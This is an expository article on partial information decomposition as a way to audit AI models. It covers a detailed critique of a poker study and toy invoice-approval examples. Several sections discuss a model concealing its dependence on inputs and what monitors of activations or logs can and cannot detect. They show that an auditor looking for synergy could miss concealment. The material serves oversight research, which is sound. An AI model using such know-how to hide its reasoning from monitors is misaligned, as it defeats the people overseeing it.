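# Partial information decomposition as an audit tool: what a model's outputs reveal about its behaviour and what only its hidden state reveals

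## What is measured: information and its four parts

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It applies when two or more variables, the sources, carry information about another variable, the target. With two sources, PID splits that information into four parts: one that either source provides by itself, one that only the first provides, one that only the second provides, and one that is available only from both together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two extremes with letters. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, a reader needs both to learn anything about the message. If both letters contain the same plain text, either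 one is enough.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID). One of its motivating problems was how to tell whether several neurons repeat the same signal about a stimulus or encode it jointly. Neuroscience still supplied most of the applications when *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions* (Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the field. *Gene Regulatory Network Inference from Single-Cell Data Using Multivariate Information Measures* (Chan, Stumpf and Babtie, 2017) used PID to infer which genes regulate which others. Liardi and colleagues also list work on cellular automata and labour markets, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes PID for language models, groups of AI agents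 and human-AI teams. A study of online poker applied PID to experts' bets and found that they depend on public information in a way that an outsider cannot reconstruct without the private cards.

An auditor of an AI model may be in much the same position as that outsider. Suppose a company uses a language model to either approve each invoice for payment or refer it to staff. An outside auditor has a log of the prompts, replies, any visible reasoning and actions so far. An engineer inside the company has the same log and a recording of the model's internal activations. Both try to predict what the model will do with the next invoice. If the engineer predicts no better than the auditor, access to the activations adds nothing for this purpose. If the engineer does better, we would like to know by how much, and whether the advantage comes from the activations alone or from combining them with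 the log.

T is the target, here the model's next action. O is the log of everything an outside observer has recorded. H is the hidden state, the activations the network computes while processing text, which an outsider does not see.

### From text to activations to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In outline, following *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), the software replaces each token by an ID number and then replaces each ID number by a vector, a long list of real numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a shared channel, the "residual stream": every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. A layer does this twice. Its attention step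 brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward step then works on each position separately. If h_ℓ stands for the vector after layer ℓ, a_ℓ for what the attention step adds and f_ℓ for what the feed-forward step adds, the update that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + f_ℓ

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the procedure.

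The hidden activations are the numbers a model computes between the input text and the output token, mainly the vector at each position after each layer. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Storing the vector after every layer takes 131,072 numbers per token, or about 131 million for a transcript of a thousand tokens, while the log of the same exchange contains only the thousand tokens.

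The number of values in a hidden state is a poor guide to how much information it carries. Most of them may have nothing to do with whether the model approves an invoice, and many may repeat what the text already makes plain. But an ordinary transcript does leave things out. A model that gave the word "approve" a probability of 51 per cent and a model that gave it 99 per cent can produce the same log, although their final vectors differ. We need a unit of measurement to find out how much such differences matter for a given target.

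### Uncertainty in bits

The basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable before anyone has looked at a source. For a target with possible values t, each with probability p(t), it is

Ent(T) = Σ p(t) log₂(1/p(t))

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two independent fair coins have 2. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions one needs to pin down the value. If the invoice model approves half of all invoices, its next action carries 1 bit of uncertainty.

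Mutual information, I(T;O), is the number of bits by which knowing O reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(T;O) = Ent(T) − Ent(T|O)

where Ent(T|O) is the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows O. Timme and Lapish give the example of two linked coins. Each looks fair on its own, but they land the same way up 80 per cent of the time. Seeing one coin lowers the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The auditor is in the same situation if the log supports a guess about the next action that is right four times in five, whichever way the model decides. It may come as a surprise that 80 per cent accuracy corresponds to barely more than a quarter of the available information, but a coin toss would already have been right half the time.

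Because mutual information is an average, rare events contribute very little to it. If the model approves 999 invoices in every 1,000 and refers one, the entropy of its action is about 0.011 bits, and no source can carry more information than that about the action, even if it predicts the exception perfectly. An auditor concerned about one harmful action in a thousand should therefore not conclude from a low value that the problem is minor. The auditor should choose the target, or the set of cases, so that the rare action makes up a fair share of the data, and report that choice with the result.

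Conditional mutual information, I(T;H|O), is what H adds for someone who already knows O:

I(T;H|O) = Ent(T|O) − Ent(T|O,H)

Knowing a third variable can raise or lower the information that two others share. If three coins always land alike, any two share 1 bit, but they share 0 bits for someone who has seen the third, since there is nothing left to learn. If two fair coins are independent and a third shows heads exactly when at least one of them does, the first two share no information, but they share 0.19 bits for someone who has seen the third. In the invoice case, if the engineer can guess right 95 per cent of the time using the log and activations together, that corresponds to 0.71 bits. The auditor had 0.28 bits from the log alone, so the activations add 0.44 bits (the figures are rounded).

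Timme and Lapish caution that a quantity of information is not a model of how a system works, and this applies fully to audits. The engineer can infer from the figure of 0.44 bits that the activations have some relation to the action beyond what the log reveals, but not which computation produces that relation or whether the reason for it is innocent.

### The four parts

The engineer's 0.44 bits could have come about in quite different ways. Perhaps the activations alone contain a plain sign of the coming decision that never reaches the text. Or perhaps the activations are uninformative by themselves and only become useful next to something in the log. Conditional mutual information lumps these possibilities together, and PID is an attempt to pull them apart. It posits four parts, also known as atoms:

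- redundant information, R, which the log and the hidden state each provide by themselves;
- unique information of the log, U_O, which the log provides and the hidden state does not;
- unique information of the hidden state, U_H, which the hidden state provides and the log does not;
- synergistic information, S, which is available only to someone who knows both.

The three mutual informations that one can measure are then sums of these parts:

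I(T;O) = R + U_O

I(T;H) = R + U_H

I(T;O,H) = R + U_O + U_H + S

Subtracting I(T;O) from I(T;O,H) gives the engineer's advantage, I(T;H|O) = U_H + S. Riedl and Rosas present this as a finer version of the ordinary chain rule of information.

Three small cases, also used by Williams and Beer, isolate the different kinds of information. Let the target be a single fair bit, with 0 for "approve" and 1 for "refer". When the log and the hidden state are both copies of the target, all the information is redundant. When the hidden state is a copy and the log always reads the same, all the information is unique to the hidden state. In the third case, the exclusive-or, the log O and the hidden state H are independent fair bits, and the model approves when they match and refers when they differ. An auditor who sees O = 0 knows that the model approves if H is 0 and refers if H is 1, but these are equally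 likely, so the auditor has learned nothing about the action. Seeing only H is just as uninformative. The two bits together determine the action, so all the information is synergistic.

| Case | I(T;O) | I(T;H) | I(T;O,H) | R | U_O | U_H | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O and H both copy T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H copies T, O is constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T is the exclusive-or of O and H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

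In the exclusive-or case, if a company gave its transcripts to one team of auditors and its activations to another, and the teams never pooled their records, each could honestly report that its material contained no information about the model's decisions. Yet the two records together would determine every decision. If the information were unique to the hidden state, the team with the activations would find it on its own.

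### Three equations, four unknowns

In the table the answer looks inevitable, and it is: the three equations, together with the rule that no part may be negative, leave only one solution in each row. This is a peculiarity of pure cases. In general there are three measurable quantities and four unknown parts, so one part stays free. Writing everything in terms of R makes this visible:

U_O = I(T;O) − R

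U_H = I(T;H) − R

S = I(T;O,H) − I(T;O) − I(T;H) + R

All three equations still hold if R and S increase by some amount and both unique parts decrease by the same amount. Requiring that no part be negative only limits R to a range. R cannot exceed the smaller of I(T;O) and I(T;H), because a unique part would then be negative, and it cannot be less than I(T;O) + I(T;H) − I(T;O,H), because the synergy S would then be negative.

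The invoice model shows how wide the limits can be. The log gave 0.28 bits and the two sources together gave 0.71. Suppose the activations alone support a guess that is right 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to 0.53 bits. R may then lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.28 bits. At the lower end there is no synergy and the hidden state has 0.44 bits of unique information. At the upper end the hidden state's unique information drops to 0.25 bits and the synergy rises to 0.18. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether synergy exists, even with the same data and correct arithmetic. They would still agree that the engineer's advantage, U_H + S, is 0.44 bits, but not on how it divides between the two terms.

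Finding the four parts requires a fourth equation that defines one of them, most often redundancy. The other three then follow by subtraction. Classical information theory does not provide this definition, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 competing approaches, with no consensus.

### Why interaction information is not enough

Before 2010 researchers who wanted to tell synergy from redundancy mostly used a single number, interaction information, which goes back to McGill in 1954. It is the information that H gives about T to someone who knows O, minus the information that H gives about T to someone who does not:

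I(T;H|O) − I(T;H)

Putting the four parts into the formula gives (U_H + S) − (R + U_H), which is S − R, or synergy minus redundancy. A positive value was usually taken to mean synergy and a negative value redundancy. This works well enough for the pure cases, where the exclusive-or scores +1 bit and the two copies score −1. But as Williams and Beer pointed out, the value is only the difference between the two quantities, so it doesn't show how much of either is present.

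*Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) gives a clear example of redundancy and synergy cancelling out. The target consists of two bits. One appears in both the log and the hidden state. The other is the exclusive-or of two further bits, one in the log and one in the hidden state. This system has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, so its interaction information is zero, the same as if the hidden state were unrelated to anything. A negative value doesn't rule out synergy either. Williams and Beer consider a target with three equally likely values, say approve, refer and reject. One source reveals only whether the value is "reject", and the other only whether it is "refer". By their measure, this system has 0.58 bits of redundancy and 0.33 bits of synergy. Its interaction information is −0.25 bits, which would usually be read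 as redundancy alone.

Suppose the target again consists of two bits, but the log contains one, the hidden state contains the other, and the two sources share no information. Most people would say that each source has 1 bit of unique information. Yet the log alone gives 1 bit, the hidden state alone gives 1 bit and the two together give 2, as in Griffith and Ho's mixed example. No formula built only from those three quantities, including interaction information, can distinguish the two systems. A definition of redundancy that distinguishes them has to use something more, such as which values of the target each source tells apart. Both sources reveal the same bit of the target in the mixed example but different bits here.

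With three sources, the sign of interaction information no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy. An auditor might well want a third source, such as a concealed instruction that the company feeds to the model. Williams and Beer compare a target that is the exclusive-or of three independent bits, which can't be predicted at all without all three, with a target that three sources copy, which can be predicted from any one of them. Interaction information is +1 bit in both cases.

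## Observational evidence: 1.75 million hands of online poker

Seth Frey, Dominic Albino and Paul Williams wanted to know how good poker players can respond to their opponents without becoming predictable. They released their study as a preprint in 2016 and published it in *Cognitive Science* in 2018. Williams had introduced PID with Beer in 2010, and Albino used to play poker professionally, according to UC Davis' *Success Is Not Just How You Play Your Cards*. They used Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, I_min, to supply the missing fourth equation.

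The game was no-limit Texas Hold'em between two players. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five community cards are dealt face up during the hand. A hand has up to four rounds of betting, in which a player can fold (give up the hand), check (pass without betting) or put money in. If neither player folds, the hand ends in a showdown and the better cards win. If one player folds, the other takes the pot and neither has to show their cards, so most of the private cards are missing from the data.

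### Players, bets and cards

The hands come from a collection that academics assembled over about three weeks in 2009. Frey, Albino and Williams kept those from the site PokerStars, about 9.3 million hands at tables of two to nine players, and used them to work out each player's average earnings and the boundaries between categories. The analysis covers only the 1,750,233 hands between two players. The stakes ran from $0.25 to $10, measured by the big blind, a compulsory bet that one player makes before seeing any cards. About three in five of these hands came from the $0.50 and $1 tables.

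"Sharks" were players with a positive average profit per hand, about 10 to 15 per cent of the total. "Fish" were the worse half of the losing players. The team left out the better half of the losers because some may have been good players on a bad run. Three weeks' profit is still a rough measure of skill, since a weak player can also have a lucky run. The journal version reduces this problem by including only people who played at least 100 hands, according to UConn Today's *Poker Has a 'Tell' About Strategic Thinkers*, which puts the number of players at more than 35,000. The figures below come from the 2016 version, which doesn't have this filter.

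The decomposition has one target and two sources, and each variable has three possible states. K is the private input, which the player sees and the opponent does not.

| Variable | Role | States |
|---|---|---|
| The player's wager | target, T | none (a fold or a check), small, large |
| The opponent's wager | public source, O | none, small, large |
| The player's hand strength | private source, K | not observed, weak, strong |

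These categories are coarse. A wager counts as small if it is no bigger than the big blind and large otherwise, so at a table with a $2 big blind, bets of $3 and $200 both count as large. A hand counts as strong if it ranks in the upper half of recorded hands at that stake, which usually means anything better than a low pair.

The labels "public" and "private" also fit only roughly. Hand strength depends partly on the community cards, which the opponent can see. Besides his own wager, the opponent knows the size of the pot, the earlier bets and perhaps hundreds of previous hands. Frey, Albino and Williams argue that his wager can stand in for all of this, because public information that matters will influence both players' bets. That may tend to be true, but the wager variable has only three states, so it can carry at most 1.58 bits. The outsider in their calculation, who can't reconstruct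 a shark's behaviour, knows only whether the opponent bet nothing, a little or a lot.

### How I_min divides the information

The definition starts from specific information, which is the information a source gives about one particular state of the target. For the opponent's wager O and a wager t by the player it is

I(T=t;O) = Σ p(o|t) log₂ [p(o|t)/p(o)]

where the sum runs over the three states of O. Averaging this over all values of t, weighted by how often each occurs, gives back the ordinary mutual information I(T;O). Redundancy by I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' specific informations for each state and then averages:

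R = Σ p(t) min{I(T=t;O), I(T=t;K)}

For each state, the synergy is then whatever the two sources provide together beyond what the better one provides alone.

This explains the 0.58 bits of redundancy and 0.33 bits of synergy in Williams and Beer's "approve, refer, reject" example. In poker terms, the opponent's wager reveals only whether the player bets large, and her cards reveal only whether she bets nothing. If she makes a small bet, each source rules out one of three equally likely possibilities, which is worth 0.58 bits. If she makes a large bet, the opponent's wager identifies it (1.58 bits), while her cards only rule out "none" (0.58 bits). If she bets nothing, the figures are reversed. The smaller figure is always 0.58, so the redundancy is 0.58 bits. The two sources together always identify her bet, but this improves on the best single source only when the bet is small, by 1 bit.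 Small bets are a third of the total, so the synergy is 0.33 bits. The usual criticism of I_min is that it treats the two sources' contributions as the same information even when they rule out different things, as they do for the small bet.

Frey, Albino and Williams reported all four parts separately for each wager size instead of averaging them, because common events, such as small bets, can obscure patterns that occur only in rarer ones.

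### Sharks and fish

The team calculated the parts for both groups and used 500 bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the data with replacement, to see how much the estimates might vary by chance. The total information I(T;O,K) was about the same for sharks and fish, but fish had more unique information from the opponent's wager and less redundancy and synergy. The cards had no unique information in the main analysis.

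Because of that zero, the result depends less on PID than it seems to. In general, U_K + S is the information the cards add once the opponent's wager is known, I(T;K|O). If U_K is zero, the synergy equals I(T;K|O), which needs no definition of redundancy. The total is the same for both groups, so sharks' higher synergy means that their I(T;O) must be lower. In ordinary information theory terms, the opponent's wager alone predicts a shark's action less well than a fish's, and adding the cards improves the prediction more for the shark.

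Because U_K is zero, R already equals its upper limit, I(T;K). Minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets R to the smaller of I(T;O) and I(T;K), would therefore give the same four numbers. Any other definition that keeps the parts from going negative could only lower R. Synergy would then fall by the same amount, and the unique information of the cards and of the opponent's wager would each rise by that amount. Sharks might no longer lead on synergy, but they would still lead on U_K + S, because that sum would not change.

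By these figures, a shark's bet reveals more about her cards than a fish's does, which fits poorly with the researchers' statement that sharks use information without "tipping their hands". Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so I(T;K|O) is also the amount that the player's bet reveals about her cards to someone who knows the opponent's wager, and the opponent knows both bets. A shark is better than a fish at hiding how the opponent's betting affects her own.

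### The "encryption" reading

Frey, Albino and Williams see this as a way out of a dilemma. A player who bets at random is unpredictable but makes no use of the information in her opponent's bets. If she responds to those bets in a fixed way, the opponent can learn to steer her. They argue that experts respond to the same bet differently depending on their own cards, which then work like the private key in a cryptographic system. UC Davis quotes Frey as saying, "As long as their cards are private, their behavior is encrypted."

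A purely encrypted player would raise in response to a large bet only when her hand is strong, and in response to a small bet only when it is weak. If strong and weak hands are equally likely, her opponent sees her raise half the time whatever he bets, so he cannot tell that his bets affect her. This is the exclusive-or again. Real sharks are far from this pure case because their wagers still shared information with their opponents' wagers. "Encrypted" is therefore a matter of degree here, and the study compares more encrypted play with less encrypted play.

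The researchers do not insist that the concealment is deliberate, since it could be a side effect of weighing cards and bets together more thoroughly. They offer the equal totals as evidence for intent, because if sharks were only trying to extract more information, they should have more of it. A sceptical poker player might doubt that much follows from this in either direction, since a player can profit from responding to the right information without responding to more of it. The equal totals also count against the researchers' suggestion that sharks are more predictable than fish to someone with all the information. The sharks' betting was no more varied than the fish's. At the $1 tables, the frequencies of the three wagers give an entropy of 1.43 bits for both groups.

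They concede that the concealment has a limit. A player who wins at showdown shows her cards, and an opponent who sees enough showdowns can learn her rule for combining cards and bets. They describe winning a pot this way as selling some information about one's algorithm. Frey told UConn Today that most online experts build files on their opponents' behaviour and even collect or buy records of past hands. Knowing a player's rule helps an opponent infer her cards from her bets in later hands, though it doesn't reveal them outright.

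### Causes and robustness checks

The results so far show only statistical dependence. To claim that the cards and the opponent's bets *influence* the player's wager, the researchers rely on the rules of the game. They argue that the player's wager is the only one of the three variables that both others can affect, so any synergy or redundancy must be about it. The cards are dealt before anyone bets, so no wager can change them. The cards could be linked to the opponent's wager through cheating, or through the slight dependence between the two hands (if one player holds the ace of hearts, the other does not), but the researchers assume both away. The cards could also affect the opponent's wager through the player's own bets, but that is a single channel, and synergy needs two. The researchers treat anything else that affects both players, such as their shared history, as public information,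 which the opponent's wager represents.

The remaining problem is that bets influence later bets. The main analysis includes only the player who acts second in a round, and is therefore responding to the first player, but it pools all rounds of all hands as if they were independent. The team repeated the decomposition on three other selections of the data.

One check used only the first round of betting, so each hand contributed a single observation, unaffected by earlier betting in the same hand. No community cards had been dealt, so hand strength was private, and the researchers could use a standard ranking of the 169 distinct starting hands that accounts for their chances of improving. Sharks again showed more synergy and less unique information from the opponent's wager, especially when they bet large. The cards now provided some unique information too. This is probably the most useful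 of the checks because it addresses two objections at once.

Another check included the player who acts first. The results hardly changed, except that small wagers showed a different pattern depending on position. This check is harder to interpret because, when the player acts first, the opponent's wager comes after the bet it is supposed to influence. The researchers suggest that sharks anticipate the wager, but they also note that the dependence between rounds could produce the same figures.

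The remaining check used only the rounds in which the player's cards were recorded, about 15 per cent of the total. In these rounds, the average difference between sharks and fish disappeared. A difference remained only for large wagers, where sharks had less unique information from the opponent's wager and slightly more synergy.

### The missing cards

In the main analysis, about 85 per cent of hand-strength values are "not observed", which Frey, Albino and Williams treat as a third state alongside weak and strong. They expect the missing cards to make them underestimate synergy uniformly, so that the difference between the groups would still hold. A small calculation shows that this is doubtful even if cards go missing purely at random.

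Suppose a player bets whenever her hand is strong, which is half the time, and the opponent's wager matches hers in 80 per cent of cases. With every card on record, the cards provide 0.72 bits of unique information about her bets, and there is no synergy. If 85 per cent of the cards are then deleted at random, her behaviour is unchanged, but under I_min the cards' unique information falls to zero and 0.11 bits of synergy appear. The remaining cards still show whether she bet in cases where the opponent's wager does not. But because the cards are now the weaker source overall, I_min counts everything they provide by themselves as redundant and the gain from having both sources as synergy. The main analysis of the real data also found zero unique information from the cards and some synergy.

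Cards are not missing from the data at random, because a player who folds never shows her hand. Her hand strength is therefore recorded as "not observed" whenever she folds, and as "weak" or "strong" only if she did not fold at any point in the hand. So "not observed" is partly a result of the wager that hand strength is supposed to explain. It also depends on the opponent, because there is no showdown if he folds. The argument that no wager can affect the cards is therefore correct for the cards players hold, but not for the cards as recorded.

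In an extreme case, both players ignore their cards and each tosses a coin to decide whether to stay in or fold. The record shows her cards only if both stay. The target is her decision, and the two sources are his decision and whether her cards appear in the record. His decision alone gives no information about hers. The record alone gives 0.31 bits, since her cards appear only if she stayed. Together they give 0.50 bits, because the record reveals her decision if he stayed and nothing about it if he folded. So although neither player used their cards, any definition with non-negative parts gives 0.19 bits of synergy between his decision and the record of her cards.

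| Invented example | I(T;O) | I(T;K) | I(T;O,K) | R | U_O | U_K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets follow the cards, all cards on record | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Same bets, 85% of cards deleted at random | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Coin tosses, cards on record only if both stay | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Distortions of this kind matter more for the comparison because they affect sharks and fish unequally. Sharks' cards were on record more often at six of the seven stakes, with 19 per cent for sharks and 16 per cent for fish at the $1 tables, and 16 and 12 per cent at the $6 tables. If cards went missing at random, I(T;K|O) would be proportional to the share on record, so at the $1 tables two groups who played identically would appear to differ by about a fifth. The study's definition of skill may contribute to the gap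 in recording. It defines sharks as players who won money, and at many sites the loser of a showdown can discard her cards unseen, so winners' cards are more likely to be recorded.

This makes the analysis with complete records the most important of the four, though the researchers present it as one of several that support each other. All four use the same collection of hands, and the other three have missing cards. The researchers attribute the lack of an average difference to noise in the "none" category. That is plausible, because a player who reaches showdown has never folded, so every "none" in these records must be a check. A real difference may also be harder to detect with less data. But this analysis has its own selection problem, because it covers only players who stayed to the end and mostly won. It supports a fairly narrow claim about large bets in such hands, where the researchers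 describe the effect on synergy as small.

### Other games, and the prospects for a re-analysis

*Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) applied related measures to an opponent that can see everything. Three rhesus monkeys had played more than 268,000 rounds of matching pennies against a computer. In each round, both sides chose left or right, and the monkey got a reward if the choices matched. One version of the program searched the monkey's past choices for patterns to exploit, and a second version also searched past rewards.

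Against the first program, the monkeys' choices depended increasingly on the previous round, mainly on whether it had brought a reward. For one monkey, this dependence reached nearly 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. Against the second program, the dependence shrank over time. Harré subtracted the information that each of three variables (the monkey's last choice, the computer's last choice and the reward) provided alone from what they provided together. This gives a lower bound on the information in their interactions, not a full PID. The comparison with poker is still suggestive. The monkeys had no private cards, so once the program had access to everything their choices depended on, they could become less predictable only by depending less on the past. If the poker result holds, sharks did not have to give up any information in total.

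Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl in which ten language-model agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see each other's proposals and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. With MMI as the redundancy measure, Riedl found synergy between pairs of agents about their joint next move, and the result was the same with a second redundancy measure. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination. The game had no opponent, so it has no bearing on whether synergy conceals anything.

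No re-analysis of the poker hands with another redundancy measure appears to have been published, although data for one exist. *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* (2025) contains about 3.1 million PokerStars hands from July 2009, at stakes that cover the same range, but this is only a third of the number that Frey, Albino and Williams started from. The zero means that, in the main analysis, a new measure could only move information between the parts within known limits. Better records of the cards would help more than a new measure. The same collection includes about 279 million two-player no-limit hands from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, with duplicates, and 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus. The organiser of a match between programs can log both players' cards even when one side folds. With such logs, one could calculate the four parts from all the cards, then delete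 the cards that a human opponent would not have seen, and measure how much synergy the deletion creates.

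## Mathematical evidence: what carries over from poker to a language model

In the poker study, the target was a player's wager, and the sources were her opponent's wager and her own cards. An audit of a language model needs the same three roles. The target T is the model's next action, such as approving an invoice, and the public source is the log O. The private source could be either a private input K, such as an instruction that the company adds to the prompt without showing the auditor, or the hidden state H.

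The private input corresponds more closely to a poker player's cards than the hidden state does. A player's cards do not contain her opponent's bet, and a concealed instruction need not contain anything from the log. But the network computes its hidden state from the prompt, so the hidden state can contain everything in both the log and the concealed instruction. An auditor who uses the hidden state instead of the private input gets a different decomposition, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

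The log and the recording of activations must both end just before the action. If the recording includes one more token, it contains the action itself, and the activations will seem to resolve all the uncertainty that the log leaves. The auditor must also decide whether to predict what the model does or what it ought to do. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), which separates the contributions of images and text to a model's answers, uses the model's own predicted probabilities rather than the correct labels. An audit of behaviour should make the same choice, because a model's actions can be perfectly predictable even when they are wrong.

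### The value of internal access

The outsider has I(T;O) bits of information about T, and internal access adds I(T;H|O) = U_H + S. Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, derive the same relation for neurons that combine two kinds of input. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) defines a PID as any set of quantities that satisfies the equations linking the parts to the mutual informations. These equations alone fix the sum U_H + S, so it doesn't depend on the definition of redundancy, as the invoice example showed.

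The logical AND is a good test. Suppose the model refers an invoice to staff exactly when two independent fair bits are both 1. One bit is in the log and the other is in the concealed instruction. The log gives 0.311 bits of information about the action and the two sources together give 0.811, so the concealed bit adds 0.5. Wibral and colleagues report that, under three established definitions, the sources share 0.311 bits, the synergy is 0.5 bits and neither source has any unique information. *Redundant Information Neural Estimation* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter notion of redundancy, under which the two sources share nothing. Each source then has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy falls to 0.189. The concealed bit's unique information and the synergy still add up to 0.5.

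An auditor can therefore report how much an outsider can reconstruct, and how much internal access adds, without PID. PID's only contribution is to split the second figure into the information the hidden state provides by itself (U_H) and the information it provides only in combination with the log (S). The split would matter, for example, to a company that wants to monitor the activations alone, because such a monitor could use U_H but not S.

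### Where the 0.531 bits go

Let O and K be independent fair bits. O might record whether the supplier is new, and K might be a concealed flag on the invoice. The model approves when the two bits match and refers when they differ, except that it does the opposite in one case out of ten. (These errors stand for the randomness with which the software draws tokens.) So T equals O exclusive-or K with 10 per cent errors. Someone who knows both bits still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the action:

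Ent(T|O,K) = 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469

I(T;O,K) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531

Neither bit alone gives any information about the action, so redundancy and both unique parts are zero, and all 0.531 bits are synergy. This is the same case as the purely encrypted poker player, with a little noise added.

A second model ignores K and copies O, also with 10 per cent errors. The total is again 0.531 bits, but now all of it is unique to the log.

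Next, we replace K with a hidden state that contains both O and K. For the exclusive-or model, the hidden state alone gives 0.531 bits, and the log adds nothing to it. Those bits were synergy and are now the hidden state's unique information. For the copying model, the 0.531 bits were the log's unique information and are now redundancy.

| Model | Second source | I(T;O) | I(T;second) | Total | R | U_O | U_second | S |
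|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T follows O exclusive-or K | K | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| T follows O exclusive-or K | H = (O, K) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| T copies O | K | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| T copies O | H = (O, K) | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same model, which hides its dependence on the log equally well in both. When the sources are the log and the activations, the concealment shows up as unique information of the hidden state, not as synergy. An auditor who has read the poker study and looks for synergy could therefore find none and wrongly conclude that the model isn't hiding anything. To find out whether the model combines public and private information as sharks seem to, the auditor has to use K as the source.

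The same thing happens when several kinds of information are present at once. In an example adapted from *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), the target consists of three fair bits. The hidden state contains the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit scrambled by a random key. The log contains the second bit and the key. The first bit is therefore unique to the hidden state, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic. But if the network has processed the log, its hidden state may also contain the key. The third bit then becomes unique to the hidden state too, so the unique information rises from 1 bit to 2 and the synergy falls from 1 bit to 0.

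### When one source determines the other

These examples follow from a general rule. Suppose H determines O, meaning that someone with the activations could work out the whole log from them. The log then adds nothing to the hidden state, so I(T;O,H) = I(T;H). In terms of the four parts,

R + U_O + U_H + S = R + U_H

and therefore U_O + S = 0. If no part can be negative, both are zero. What remains is R = I(T;O) and U_H = I(T;H) − I(T;O). All four parts follow from ordinary mutual information, and the choice of redundancy measure makes no difference.

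Now suppose that O determines H, as it does if the log contains the full text that the network processed, the weights are fixed and nobody has concealed anything. Then I(T;O,H) = I(T;O), so U_H + S = 0 and internal access adds no information about T. This holds for any target, including whether an answer was deceptive, because H can be calculated from the log and so can't contain information that the log lacks.

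If each source determines the other, only redundancy is left, and R = I(T;O) = I(T;H).

To conclude from a zero sum that both parts are zero, we need the condition that no part is negative. *Partial Information Decomposition of Electronic Observables Along a Reaction Coordinate* (2026) points out that Williams and Beer's measure I_min meets this condition for two sources, but not every definition does. Under a definition that allows negative values, U_O could be 0.1 bits and S −0.1 bits. The value of internal access is the sum of the two, so it would still be zero when O determines H.

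For the next token, the first case doesn't require the hidden state to preserve the whole log. The token's probabilities depend only on the vector at the final position after the last layer, so once that vector is known, the log can't improve the prediction, even if the vector has lost most of the prompt. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call a variable that screens off another from the target in this way a "Markov blanket". If the model writes a paragraph about the invoice before making its decision, it will also draw on the vectors at earlier positions. The recording must then include those vectors, unless the final vector identifies the whole prompt.

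### Do language models preserve the whole prompt?

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the map from text to the final vector is almost surely injective, which means that different texts produce different vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that several components of a transformer can map different inputs to the same output. But a language model receives only sequences of tokens, which are a tiny subset of the inputs these components could take.

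The theorem covers transformers that predict each token from the preceding ones. It requires a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum text length, and network components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Injectivity then holds with probability one.

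The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that gives the texts different final vectors. If the texts differ in their last token, the chosen weights make the final vector depend only on that token and its position. If they differ earlier, the weights make one attention head carry the first differing token to the end. Random initial weights therefore give the two texts different final vectors with probability one. A step of gradient descent can't squash a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none, so training doesn't make the vectors coincide either.

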